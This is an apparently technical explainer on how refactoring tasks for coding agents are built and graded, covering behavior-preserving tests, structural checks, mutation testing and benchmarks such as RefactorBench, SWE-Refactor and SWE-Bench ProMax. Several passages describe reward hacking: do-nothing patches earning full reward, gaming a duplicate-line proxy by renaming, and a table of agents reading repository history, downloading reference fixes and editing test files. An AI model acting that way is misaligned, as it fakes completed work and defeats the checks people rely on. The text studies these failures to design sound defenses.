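# Refactoring Tasks for Coding Agents: Checking Behavior and Judging Code Quality

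## What is a refactoring task, and why is it hard to reward?

Refactoring means reorganizing a program's code without changing what the program does. Programmers rename things, split up long functions, merge duplicated code and move pieces between files to make the code easier to read and change later. Coding agents now do part of this work. A coding agent is a language model plus an agent harness, the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Companies and researchers train and test these agents on thousands of tasks at a time, which is only practical if a program can grade the results. For refactoring, running a project's tests gives decent evidence that the software still works as before, but almost none about whether the code is better organized.

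In an early formal account, Opdyke's *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992) defined refactorings as restructuring operations that preserve a program's behavior as long as their preconditions hold. For a rename, one precondition is that nothing else already has the new name. Proving that behavior is preserved was almost trivial for most of these operations, but a few have preconditions that are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle them for every program. Fowler's *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), which repeats the wording of his book on the subject, includes a purpose in the definition: the programmer restructures the code so that it becomes "easier to understand and cheaper to modify", while its observable behavior stays the same. A rename that preserves behavior but picks a worse name would meet Opdyke's condition but not Fowler's purpose, and most of the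 difficulty in rewarding refactoring comes from this gap between preserving behavior and improving the code.

Behavior preservation means that the changed program must do everything observable that the original did. Researchers define "observable" slightly differently. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, timing and other external effects. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) compares what the two versions do when outside code calls the public functions they share, and also requires the new version to compile.

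### A small example

Here are two functions from an imaginary web application. Each checks an email address before using it.

```python
def register(email, name):
    if not email or "@" not in email:
        raise ValueError("invalid email")
    return save_user(email.lower(), name)

def invite(email, team):
    if not email or "@" not in email:
        raise ValueError("invalid email")
    return send_invite(email.lower(), team)
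```

A programmer who notices the repetition might write this instead:

```python
def clean_email(email):
    if not email or "@" not in email:
        raise ValueError("invalid email")
    return email.lower()

def register(email, name):
    return save_user(clean_email(email), name)

def invite(email, team):
    return send_invite(clean_email(email), team)
```

The repeated check is a code smell, a recognizable pattern that often signals a design problem. The fix is a standard refactoring called Extract Method, which *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes as moving a self-contained part of a method into its own method. After the change, `register` and `invite` still raise the same error with the same message for bad addresses and still convert good ones to lower case. But making the email rule stricter now takes one edit instead of two, so a programmer can no longer create a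 bug by forgetting the second.

### From repository to training environment

An environment is a packaged task that an agent can attempt and a program can grade. To make one from the email example, a builder first picks one commit, a saved version of the repository, so that every attempt starts from the same files. The builder then installs the code in a container, an isolated system with the right language version and libraries, and confirms that the project's tests pass there. The agent receives the container and an instruction, such as "merge the duplicated email checks". It reads, edits and runs code until it stops. A grader then examines the files the agent left and returns a number, the reward.

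The agent usually can't access the grading code. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks in which an agent must move a whole repository to another language, framework, platform or build system. It keeps the grading material in a separate image that is never attached to the agent's container, and the agent works without a network connection.

Much of the work in building refactoring tasks is getting projects to run. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, built tasks from Python packages with a pipeline called RefactorForge. Of the 729 projects they assessed, 614 built successfully, 476 got as far as running tests, and 306 met the acceptance criteria, which included having at least one passing test and no failing ones. Those 306 projects yielded 5,704 tasks. Standard programming tools, rather than a language model, produced the reference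 solutions, which makes the solutions dependable but keeps the tasks narrow. Renames make up 96.4% of the tasks, and the median reference patch touches two files and changes eight lines.

One way to use such environments is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. A common one, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and rates each attempt relative to the rest of its group, so the model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. The survey sorts software tasks into ten families, which include code generation, bug repair and test writing but not refactoring. It recommends test results as the main reward wherever a program can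 run the code and check it.

The other way is supervised training on runs filtered by the grader. A strong teacher agent attempts the tasks, the grader discards the failures, and a second model learns to imitate the remaining transcripts, including the searches and commands as well as the final edits. In RefactorForge, the teacher solved 4,889 of the 5,704 tasks, and Ebrahimi and colleagues kept 4,572 of its runs after removing garbled or repetitive ones. They trained a 92-billion-parameter model on these runs, and its score on RefactorBench, a set of Python refactoring tasks, rose from 43% to 61%. A flaw in the grader does damage here too, because the second model learns to imitate any bad runs the grader accepts.

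### A perfect score for doing nothing

Coding agents are graded mostly with two kinds of tests: fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and must pass after it, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it.

A bug fix has both. The email check above wrongly accepts the address "@". A developer can write a test that checks that `register("@", "Ann")` raises an error. That test fails now and will pass once someone fixes the check, so it defines the goal. The project's other tests are pass-to-pass and check that the fix doesn't break existing behavior. An agent that submits the code unchanged fails the new test and gets no reward.

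The refactoring should preserve what `register` and `invite` already do, so every behavior test passes before the agent changes anything and should still pass afterward. All the tests are therefore pass-to-pass. A do-nothing patch, which leaves the code unchanged, gets a perfect behavior score.

Hong and colleagues state this formally for their migrations, which are much larger than a typical refactoring but must also leave behavior unchanged. Let $R_A$ be the original repository, let $T$ be a test suite made of observations of its behavior, and let $\operatorname{rate}(R;T)$ be the fraction of $T$ that a repository $R$ passes. Since the original defines the right answers, $\operatorname{rate}(R_A;T)=1$ for every possible $T$. An agent that returns $R_A$ therefore gets a perfect score. Writing more tests does not help, because the original already passes any test that the finished work has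 to pass.

In training, a reward based only on passing tests can favor doing nothing over refactoring. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the email task and earns 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. One attempt changes nothing, and seven perform the merge, but two of those break something and fail the tests. The unchanged attempt and the five successful merges each earn 1, so the training algorithm reinforces them equally. But the merge attempts average 5/7, or about 0.71, while leaving the file alone always earns 1. With this reward alone, one would expect the agent to drift toward smaller, safer edits and eventually toward none. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an experiment with an agent on Java and Python code, supports the assumption that restructuring is riskier, finding that structural edits broke behavior more often than cosmetic ones.

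Test-first programming has the same asymmetry. In the Red-Green-Refactor cycle, a developer writes a failing test (red), writes enough code to pass it (green), and then improves the design while the tests stay green. Only the second step changes a test from failing to passing. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a refactoring task needs a structural objective in addition to the behavioral one. A task builder can supply a narrow structural objective by testing the form of the code, for instance that `register` no longer contains its own check for "@". This structural check fails before the refactoring and passes after it, but it confirms only that the agent made an edit specified in advance, not that the edit was a good idea.

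### Why maintainability has no direct test

The usual name for what refactoring is supposed to improve is maintainability: how easily people or agents can understand the code later and change it correctly. ISO/IEC (2023), in the standard numbered 25010, divide the quality of a software product into nine characteristics, and maintainability is one of them. arc42, a reference site on software quality, carries a definition in the standard's current style, on which maintainability is the capability of a product to let its intended maintainers modify it effectively and efficiently. *Maintainability*, a page that explains the standard in its older wording, lists five parts:

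- modularity, so that a change to one component has little effect on the others
- reusability in other systems
- analysability, which covers finding the cause of a failure or the parts that a change would affect
- modifiability without new defects
- testability

These definitions refer almost entirely to work that somebody will do later, so no test of the finished code can determine whether it has improved. Whether `clean_email` is an improvement depends on which change comes next. If the company tightens its email rule, a developer now makes one edit instead of two. If invitations start to accept phone numbers instead, somebody has to give the two callers separate code again.

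Maintainability also depends on who maintains the code. Kazman and colleagues, in a passage that arc42 quotes, measure it as the work needed to modify and test the software, and acknowledge that this may vary with the skill and knowledge of the person doing the work. A layout that confuses a newly hired programmer may not hinder an agent that can search the repository in seconds, and a layout that hinders the agent may be clear to the programmer. Maintainability depends on the project's conventions too. If a project keeps all its checks in one file and starts their names with `check_`, a function called `clean_email` in another file is an exception that the next reader has to learn. The same function might fit the conventions of another repository.

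The closest thing to a direct test is to make later changes to the code and see how well they go. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) does this with 300 changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories, each with hidden tests. This method is slow, and a project's actual history is only one of the ways it could have developed.

Training needs a number within minutes, so builders use quality proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for maintainability, such as a complexity score, a count of warnings or a rating by another model. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried one without any training. They ran an agent on five repositories and kept an edit only if the tests passed and the project's Code Health rose. Code Health is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that combines more than 25 factors. The agent produced 93 edits that met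 both conditions, at a cost of 1,500 US dollars, and most of the five repositories' scores changed by half a point or less. A do-nothing patch no longer succeeds under such a rule, because it doesn't raise the score.

But a rule like that invites reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose the proxy counts identical lines. An agent could lower the count by merging the two email checks, or by renaming `email` to `addr` in one of them. Renaming leaves both checks in place, but the two `if` lines no longer match. The tests pass either way. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code and found gaming wherever a technique optimized a single automated quality signal. The cases range from fixes that satisfied the analysis tool but not human reviewers to models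 that learned, through reinforcement learning, to write trivial code.

### Three questions for a grader

A grader for refactoring therefore has to check whether the behavior is unchanged, whether the agent made the requested change, and whether the code is better than it was. The evidence so far is against using one of these checks as a substitute for another.

An agent can fail a refactoring task by skipping the work or by breaking the code's behavior. Hong and colleagues ran eight frontier models in various configurations, 520 runs in all, and checked separately whether the agent had carried out the migration and whether it had preserved behavior. In 30 runs the agent preserved behavior by skipping the migration, and in 252 it carried out the migration but broke something. Skipping was much rarer, but these agents were being evaluated under instructions that required a migration. The results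 don't show how often an agent would skip after months of training on a tests-only reward, and the arithmetic above gives reason to worry about that.

Tests also distinguish poorly between agents. *SmellBench* (2026) planted code smells in clean code from real projects and asked agents to remove them, and most models passed over 80% of the test cases. Partly for this reason, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks, also requires an agent to satisfy every mandatory item of a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a grader marks one by one.

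Whether the code is better is the hardest of the three questions, and careful builders sometimes leave it out. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that their pilot targets the correct execution of specified transformations and does not judge whether a refactoring improves the design. That limit is reasonable when the instruction names the edit, but it does not cover instructions that name only the goal. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, the agent was told in general terms to "improve maintainability" and mostly made safe changes. Variable renames made up 41–57% of the detected refactoring operations, and fewer than half of the runs raised the code's quality score.

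## How far can tests show that behavior is unchanged?

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. For any program P, we can write two functions. One returns 0 immediately. The other runs P, discards its output, and then returns 0. The functions behave the same if P finishes, but not if P runs forever. An algorithm that could compare every such pair could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

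Proofs are still possible for particular programs and easy for many small refactorings. But nobody has a proof ready for each of thousands of tasks in ordinary Python and Java repositories, so most graders run tests. *RefactorAssist* (2026), which presents an agent that repairs failed refactorings, checks behavior in a typical way, by compiling each refactored program and running its unit tests.

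A test suite only samples behavior. `clean_email` accepts any string, but a project might test it on five. Even if the old and new code agree on those five, they could differ on others. Liang and colleagues therefore want reviewers to describe a passing suite as evidence about the tested behavior, not as proof of equivalence.

### A refactoring that loses a check

JGit is a Java version of the version-control system Git. One of its methods creates a branch and looks up the full name of the place where the branch should start. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024) shows what happened when a GPT model refactored that method. Simplified and translated into Python, the original lines are:

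```python
full_name = None
if start is not None:
    ref = repo.find_ref(start)
    if ref is not None:
        full_name = ref.name
```

The model correctly inlined a variable elsewhere in the method, and then condensed these lines as well:

```python
full_name = repo.find_ref(start).name if start is not None else None
```

Both versions find `start` if it is the name of an existing branch, and both produce `None` if the caller gives no starting point. But if the caller gives a starting point and `find_ref` finds nothing for it, the original leaves `full_name` empty and continues, while the new version crashes when it tries to read the name of a missing object.

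Suppose the tests create one branch from an existing branch and one with no starting point. Both versions pass, and line coverage (the share of lines that the tests execute) is 100% for both. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts whether each condition has been both true and false. It would show that `ref is not None` was never false in the old code, but it would not reveal the gap in the new code, where that condition is gone. A grader that measures coverage only after the change can therefore miss the case that the agent deleted.

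Changing when an expression runs can cause similar trouble. In an excerpt from the Java program JMeter, the old code returned a counter and incremented it in the same expression. The new code converts the counter to text, stores the text in a new variable and returns that variable. Unless a line omitted from the excerpt increments the counter, its value no longer changes. A test would have to call the method twice to detect this, because the first call returns the same result in both versions.

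### How much do tests miss?

The JMeter excerpt comes from a 2012 study, *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, in which Rachatasumrit and Kim compared successive releases of three open-source Java programs, chosen partly for their large test suites. They used one tool to detect refactorings, checked its results by hand, and used another tool to trace which tests exercised which changes. Refactorings made up 8% of the changes, but 38% of the tests affected by any change exercised refactored code, as did 39 of the 80 tests that newly failed.

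That last figure doesn't show that refactoring caused half of the failures, because developers had mixed refactorings with functional changes. In one failure that Rachatasumrit and Kim traced, the fault occurred before the refactored method ran. For graders, the more useful finding is that tests exercised only 160 of the 738 refactored methods and fields, or 22%, so a passing suite gave no information about the other 78%.

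*An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* directly measured how many bad refactorings tests caught. The researchers asked a GPT model and a Gemini model to carry out 180 refactorings taken from real Java projects, and the models produced 313 solutions. Four solutions failed the 102 unit tests, 43 of which a tool had generated for the study. Three experienced developers then read the code and found 22 buggy solutions, of which 18 changed behavior and four did not compile. The tests had flagged at most four of these 22. Some code had no tests, so this result reflects missing tests as well as weak ones. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but tests won't necessarily catch a larger share of them, and could catch a smaller share if the remaining mistakes are subtler.

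Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, replaced the human readers with differential fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of inputs, and differential fuzzing feeds each input to the old and the new code and compares the results. For original code $C$, refactored code $C'$ and a set of generated inputs $I$, their measure is

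$$
\operatorname{Eq}(C,C')=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } C(i)=C'(i)\text{ for every } i\in I,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Dristi and Dwyer had six models rewrite 364 short Python problems, once to simplify them and once to make them faster. They used 2,000 test inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program. After they discarded timeouts and code that did not compile, 3,538 refactorings remained, and 933 of these (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for the weakest model.

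Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202 passed every existing test. Having more tests did not help much. The tests missed 22.4% of the faulty refactorings in the problem set with about 21 tests per problem, and 21.7% in the one with three tests per problem. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra tests mostly follow the same paths through the code.

For training, the share of rewarded submissions that are wrong is more important. If every refactoring that survived the fuzzing also passed the tests, then 2,807 refactorings passed, and 202 of them, about 7%, had changed behavior. With tests as a gate (a condition that a submission must meet to earn any reward), a training algorithm would have reinforced those 202 along with the good ones. The models are old and the programs are tiny, so I wouldn't apply the figure to current agents working on whole repositories.

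In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models refactored the same code repeatedly for readability, and 1,070 of 59,489 unit-test results (1.8%) were failures. In a typical failure, the code's main function still worked, but an edge case such as empty input did not. The lost check in JGit fits this pattern. Edge cases are also what many test suites cover least.

### Damage outside the edited file

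Short benchmark programs have no other code that depends on them. In a repository, a refactored file may work perfectly while its callers break.

In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) studied this with five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They selected 150 files that each had at least one visible connection to the rest of their repository, drawn from 15 open-source Java projects. Each model refactored each file twice, once from a single prompt and once through a workflow with separate planning and checking steps. Both times, the model received a list of the file's callers and the methods they used. This produced 1,455 complete candidate refactorings.

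In 106 candidates (7.3%), an automatic analysis found at least one caller that used a method no longer present in the refactored file. The most broken callers found was 42, for a file in the Guava library. In 290 candidates (19.9%), changes to conditions, exception handling or important calls triggered a warning that behavior might differ. The planning and checking steps made no statistically significant difference to either rate.

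The paper reports that 93.8% of candidates were "high risk", a label that marks them for review but does not mean they are broken. A candidate gets this label for one changed public signature, for example, or for five changes to its dependencies. Relevant tests gave a clear result for only 65 candidates. Of these, 60 passed, including 50 labeled high risk.

The pipeline identified 395 candidates with tests that it might run, all from the multi-step workflow, but 330 of these attempts were inconclusive, which is itself a finding. Waseem and colleagues also didn't compile the candidates, and they extracted the callers by matching text patterns, which can produce false alarms and omissions. A Java compiler would reject a call to a missing method, but in Python the mistake may not cause an error until the calling line runs, so a Python grader depends much more on tests of the callers.

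### Making the check stronger

A builder can look for weak spots in a test suite before any agent starts work. Coverage shows which code the tests never run. Mutation analysis also shows whether the tests would fail if the code they do run were wrong. A tool makes copies of the program with small deliberate errors, called mutants, and runs the suite on each one. In the email example, `clean_email` contains the line `if not email or "@" not in email`. Two tests, one with an empty address that should raise an error and one with a valid address that shouldn't, run every line of the function. But if the tool changes `or` to `and`, both tests still pass, even though the function now accepts "ann.example.org". To catch this mutant, the builder can add a test with a nonempty address that lacks an "@".

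Mutation analysis takes a lot of computation because the test suite has to run again for each mutant, or at least for each batch of mutants. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can expose them, and identifying them is again undecidable in general.

When a test suite covers little of the code's behavior, builders can add characterization tests, which record what the current code does, whether or not it is right. For example, the email check wrongly accepts "@". A characterization test would fail if the refactored code rejected it, because a refactoring should leave bugs in place unless the instruction asks for a fix.

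Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) automated a similar method in *CodeMidas*. Their tasks ask an agent to rebuild functionality removed from a codebase, so they aren't refactorings, but the same way of writing tests works for refactorings too. To write the tests, an agent calls the original code's public functions and records the results as expected values. Another pass removes requirements that the task description doesn't support, such as the exact wording of an error message or an incidental ordering. Ye and colleagues produced 5,545 training tasks this way.

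I think that last pass needs more caution for refactoring. Their task description leaves some behavior open, whereas in a refactoring the old program defines the required behavior. If another program reads the error message, changing its wording changes behavior. A builder who deletes the assertion that checks the wording makes the test fairer to agents but also lets that change go undetected.

The builder should derive characterization tests from the old code and freeze them before the agent begins. A model that writes tests after the refactoring may record a new bug as the expected answer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) also found that model-generated tests got worse after purely structural edits, and their average number fell from 13.2 to 12.1. The models often missed small text edits that changed behavior. They responded more to how much the code's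 appearance had changed than to what it did, whereas checking a refactoring requires detecting changes in behavior.

Differential testing uses the old program's outputs as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them, but valid inputs are hard to find. Dristi and Dwyer relied on input rules that GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked. For a web application, one input may consist of a database, a logged-in user and a sequence of requests, and random generation will rarely produce a useful combination.

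An agent can search more deliberately for behavioral differences. *DiffTestGen* (2026) has a language model write tests intended to make the old and new versions disagree, then tells it which changed code the tests have not yet reached. It measures coverage of the changed code in both versions, so in the JGit example it would still count the deleted condition as code to test. On 463 pull requests, which are proposed changes to real projects, it found a behavioral difference in 78.2%. Some of the others may contain no difference, but a grader still shouldn't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that behavior is unchanged.

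The tests that expose a bad refactoring can be very short. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, they ranged from 8 to 23 lines. Several only checked that a call completed without an exception, and a few read a value after calling a public method. The tests targeted known faults, so the researchers knew which behavior to check. An agent searching for an unknown fault has the harder job of working that out itself.

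Development tools try to prevent the error instead. Before renaming a function, an editor such as IntelliJ IDEA checks preconditions of the kind Opdyke described and then updates the references it can find. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* combines this with a model in a system called RefactoringMirror. RefactoringMirror compares the model's output with the original code, identifies the standard refactorings the model performed, and has IntelliJ IDEA repeat them on the original. The model's other changes are discarded. In the JGit case, RefactoringMirror would keep the inlining of the variable but discard the faulty condensed line.

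This is attractive for tasks that name a standard refactoring, but much less useful for a redesign that no menu command can reproduce. Refactoring tools also have bugs. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* looks for them by giving a model only the lines changed by Rope, a Python refactoring tool, and asking whether behavior is the same. This needs no running environment, so it can cover code that the tests don't reach. But the model has to make assumptions about the code it isn't shown. For instance, it may assume that a rename was applied consistently elsewhere, which is false when the refactoring has broken a caller. I would use such a warning to decide where to search for a counterexample, then run the code to check.

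### When a correct refactoring fails the tests

Tests can also reject good work. Suppose an agent is told to rename `register` to `create_account` and updates every use in the application. Any test that still imports `register` fails, although the application works the same for its users. But if `register` is part of a published library that other companies import, the failure is correct, because the rename breaks their programs. The grader needs to know which interfaces the task allows the agent to change.

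For an internal rename, the builder can rewrite the old tests to use the new name and keep their assertions. The rewritten tests need checking too, because a careless rewrite could make a failing test pass by no longer testing anything. Liang and colleagues point out that refactoring test code has its own requirements, such as preserving what the assertions mean and how the setup behaves.

Another option is to test through the program's outer interface. A test that submits the website's registration form works before and after the rename because it doesn't refer to the function by name. The migrations in SWE Refactor Bench are an extreme example of why this helps, since a test written in the old language often can't import code written in the new one. Outer tests keep working after more kinds of restructuring, but they tend to be slower and cover fewer edge cases. If the task introduces a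 new interface, the task builder also has to add tests for it and specify it in the instruction precisely enough for an agent to match.

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, some tests failed even on the original code, apparently because the experimental setup handled line breaks differently. The researchers reviewed every failing case by hand to separate broken functions from superficial changes, and corrected a few tests. A training run with thousands of attempts can't rely on manual review.

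A related problem is flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, often because they depend on timing, a network or the order in which tests run. If a suite has five such tests, each failing at random 2% of the time, a perfect refactoring has about a 10% chance of failing at least one ($1-0.98^5\approx0.096$). A gate that requires every test to pass would then give no credit to about one in ten correct attempts.

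Graders can repeat the tests on the original code and drop any whose results vary. Ye and colleagues run each of their tasks in six fresh containers, two with the functionality missing and four with the reference solution. The first two runs must fail and the other four must pass. This removes badly unstable tasks, but a suite that randomly fails 10% of the time still has a 66% chance of passing four times in a row. Graders can also rerun failed tests or accept a small number of failures. The refactoring benchmark CodeTaste tolerates some failing tests. With a fixed allowance, however, an agent can break something real and stay within the limit. I'd prefer an allowance limited to tests that builders have already seen fail on unchanged code.

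### Protecting the tests during training

A good test suite is of little use if the agent can alter it or find the answers. Du, Jiang and colleagues (*LEGO-RL*, 2026) encountered both problems while building a system for training coding agents with reinforcement learning. They also found graders that gave rewards unrelated to the agent's work. The percentages below are from before they added defenses.

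| Problem | Incidence | Defense |
|---|---:|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide earlier and later versions while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access from outside the agent's control |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
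| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a score of zero |

These numbers come from training on repository repairs, and refactoring creates different incentives. If the reward depends only on the old tests, an agent has no reason to tamper with them, because leaving the code unchanged already earns the full reward. Once the reward also requires a structural change, the agent can gain by weakening a test to hide what the change broke.

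Ye and colleagues keep their tests outside the agent's environment until grading. Before training begins, they also send an agent to look for leaks. This agent searches the files a future agent would see, including caches and installed copies of the project, for a way to recover the solution without doing the work. A separate reviewer checks its evidence, and the builders reject tasks with a confirmed leak. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses cover the failures they observed and may not stop every other strategy.

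An agent that renames `register` should also update the project's tests. If the grader then restores the old test files, the agent will fail even if its refactoring is correct, because those tests still use the old name. The grader therefore needs its own hidden copy of the tests, updated to use the name given in the instruction. If the instruction lets the agent choose the name, tests prepared in advance can't reliably import the function, so they have to go through an interface that the agent was told not to change.

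## Can a checker confirm that a requested refactoring was carried out?

A task builder can avoid judging quality by choosing the edit in advance. If the instruction is to rename `register` to `create_account`, the grader only has to check whether the agent did so. This works well for renames and moves. Checking gets harder as the requested change grows, because more programs could satisfy the instruction.

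### Checking a rename and a move

Most structural checks read a syntax tree. Before Python runs a file, it parses the text into a tree whose nodes represent function definitions, calls, imports and so on, and the standard `ast` module lets other programs read that tree. Suppose both functions from the email example are in a file called `accounts.py`. This check confirms the rename:

```python
import ast

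def functions_in(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        tree = ast.parse(f.read())
    return {node.name for node in tree.body
            if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef)}

def test_rename():
    names = functions_in("accounts.py")
    assert "create_account" in names
    assert "register" not in names
```

On the original code, `functions_in` returns `register` and `invite`, so the first assertion fails. On a reference solution, it returns `create_account` and `invite`, and both assertions pass. The check is therefore a fail-to-pass test, so a patch that changes nothing fails it. An agent that adds `create_account` but leaves `register` in place fails the second assertion.

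Searching the text for "register" would be less reliable, because after a correct rename the word might still occur in a comment, an error message or the name of another function, such as `register_device`. The syntax tree omits comments and stores each function's name separately, so none of these affects the result.

To confirm a move, a checker has to look at two files. If the agent was asked to move `clean_email` from `accounts.py` to `validation.py`, the function should be defined in `validation.py` and no longer in `accounts.py`. The checker should also look at the imports, because `register` still calls `clean_email`. If the agent forgets the import, the definitions pass the check, but `register` crashes when it runs.

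Before using a check, the builder runs it on the original code, where it must fail, and on the reference solution, where it must pass. If it passes on the original, agents can earn the reward by doing nothing, and if it fails on the reference, the task may be impossible. These two runs take little effort and catch many mistakes, but they test the check on only two of the programs an agent might submit.

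### Checks that reject good work or accept bad work

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes the test file for one of its tasks. The task concerns `gunzip`, a decompression function in Scrapy, a Python library for collecting data from websites. The agent has to put the function's parameters into a new class called `GunzipParams` and update every use. The tests check for this class, for statements inside it that assign `self.data` and `self.max_size`, and for a `gunzip` function with a single argument of the new type.

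A Python programmer could reasonably write the class like this:

```python
@dataclass
class GunzipParams:
    data: bytes
    max_size: int = 0
```

Python generates the assignments for a data class, so they don't appear in the file. The class holds the right values, but the tests fail because the file has no statement that assigns `self.data`, which the instruction never mentions as a requirement. Training on these tests would teach a model to avoid data classes for a reason unrelated to design. A builder could fix the tests by having them create a `GunzipParams` object and check its values.

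The same tests would pass even if `gunzip` ignored `max_size`, because they check that the class stores the value but not that the function uses it. Gautam and colleagues count a task as solved when all its syntax-tree tests pass, even if the repository's own tests fail.

In SWE-Refactor, Xu and colleagues found that some model outputs contained empty methods that compiled and passed the project's tests. Their structural check caught these because it compares the old code with the new code instead of looking for a method name. The check uses RefactoringMiner, a program that matches the syntax trees of two versions of a Java project and reports the refactorings between them. It reports an Extract Method only if code from the old method reappears in the new one. RefactoringMiner finds about 94% of the refactorings in developers' commits, so a grader that depends on it will sometimes reject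 correct work.

A check can also enforce a choice that the instruction didn't specify. Suppose an agent renames `register` to `create_account` and adds the line `register = create_account` so that old callers keep working. The check above accepts this because the new line is an assignment, not a function definition. A check that forbids the old name everywhere would reject it. The extra line is often good practice in a published library but usually clutter in a private application, so the instruction should specify whether the old name may stay.

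### How three benchmarks build and grade their tasks

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, test agents on larger changes than the other two benchmarks do.

| | RefactorBench | SWE-Refactor | SWE-Bench ProMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 1,099 | 170 |
| Code | 9 Python repositories | 18 Java projects | 70 repositories, 7 languages |
| Origin of the changes | Written for the benchmark | Developers' commits | Developers' commits |
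| Scope | 4.3 files on average | Refactorings of single methods | 11.5 source files on average |
| Requirement to pass | All syntax-tree tests | Compilation, project tests and RefactoringMiner | All selected tests |
| Best result in the main comparison | 35% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed instructions) | 41.6% (DeepSeek-V3) | 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |

Gautam and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest refactorings and kept those that affected several files. Experienced Python programmers then wrote the solutions and tests. This gives each task a clear goal, but the projects' maintainers hadn't asked for any of the changes. One task renames a function in the web framework Flask from `send_from_directory` to `send_from_directory_helper`, while the rest of Flask continues to use the old name. In the paper's successful run, the agent imports the renamed function under its old name. A checker can confirm that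 edit, but it seems to offer Flask's maintainers little benefit.

Xu and colleagues started from refactorings that developers had made. They used an analysis tool to remove commits that also contained bug fixes or other changes, and kept only refactorings that compiled and were covered by at least one test. They inspected 200 of these by hand and found no unrelated changes. At least one developer thought each edit worth making, although that doesn't prove the edit improved the code.

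For ProMax, Shi and colleagues began with 29,782 commits from after January 2025 whose messages contained the word "refactor". Experts, with help from language models, rewrote the messages as precise instructions and removed unsuitable tests, leaving 170 tasks. Such tests had also been a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of Python bug reports. When OpenAI audited tasks that models had failed in that benchmark, it found flaws in nearly 60% of them. Some tests required incidental details of the original solution, and others checked behavior missing from the task description.

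Many ProMax tasks are not pure refactorings. A model classified 43.5% of the tasks as including new features and 41.2% as including bug fixes. One task requires changing a charting program so that it schedules work by the hour instead of by the day, and an agent that preserved the old behavior exactly would fail. A ProMax score therefore measures how well an agent makes large coordinated changes, which is related to refactoring but broader.

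ProMax also has no separate structural check. It relies on the tests that developers changed in the same commit as the code. If the commit renamed a function, the updated tests call the new name and fail on the old code. But if it reorganized code behind an unchanged interface, as merging the two email checks would, ordinary behavior tests pass with or without the refactoring. Shi and colleagues had experts confirm that each task's tests pass only after the correct refactoring, so this part of the grading depends on their review. *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, instead combines tests with an average of 81 static rules per task.

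On SWE-Refactor, 554 of DeepSeek-V3's attempts compiled and passed the tests, and RefactoringMiner found the requested refactoring in 674. Only 457 met both conditions, so 97 attempts passed the tests without the requested refactoring, and 217 contained it but failed to compile or broke a test. The model would have scored 50% with the tests alone and 61% with RefactoringMiner alone, instead of 42%.

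These models are old, and newer agents do much better on simple edits. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex a sample of 200 tasks. It solved 83% of those with a single refactoring and 39% of the 33 that combined two, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. Most failures were partial edits or a different transformation from the one requested. Some of those other transformations may have produced equally good designs, but a checker that looks for the requested one has to reject them.

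Agents also leave large changes unfinished. In ProMax, 90% of developers' solutions changed no more than about 20 files, while 90% of attempts by the two models Shi and colleagues examined changed no more than about 10. The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed callers, configuration files or test fixtures. Gautam and colleagues saw similar failures in 2024-era agents, none of which solved a task that required changes to more than six files. A developer with an editor and five minutes per task solved 87% of the tasks.

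Some of those early failures came from the harness. The agent's editing tool rejected changes that introduced errors, a check that had helped with bug fixes. But a rename across several files breaks the program until the last file is updated, so the tool blocked steps that the task required. Results have risen a lot since then, and on a later conference poster, Gautam and colleagues report 76% for a custom agent with a reasoning model overseeing it.

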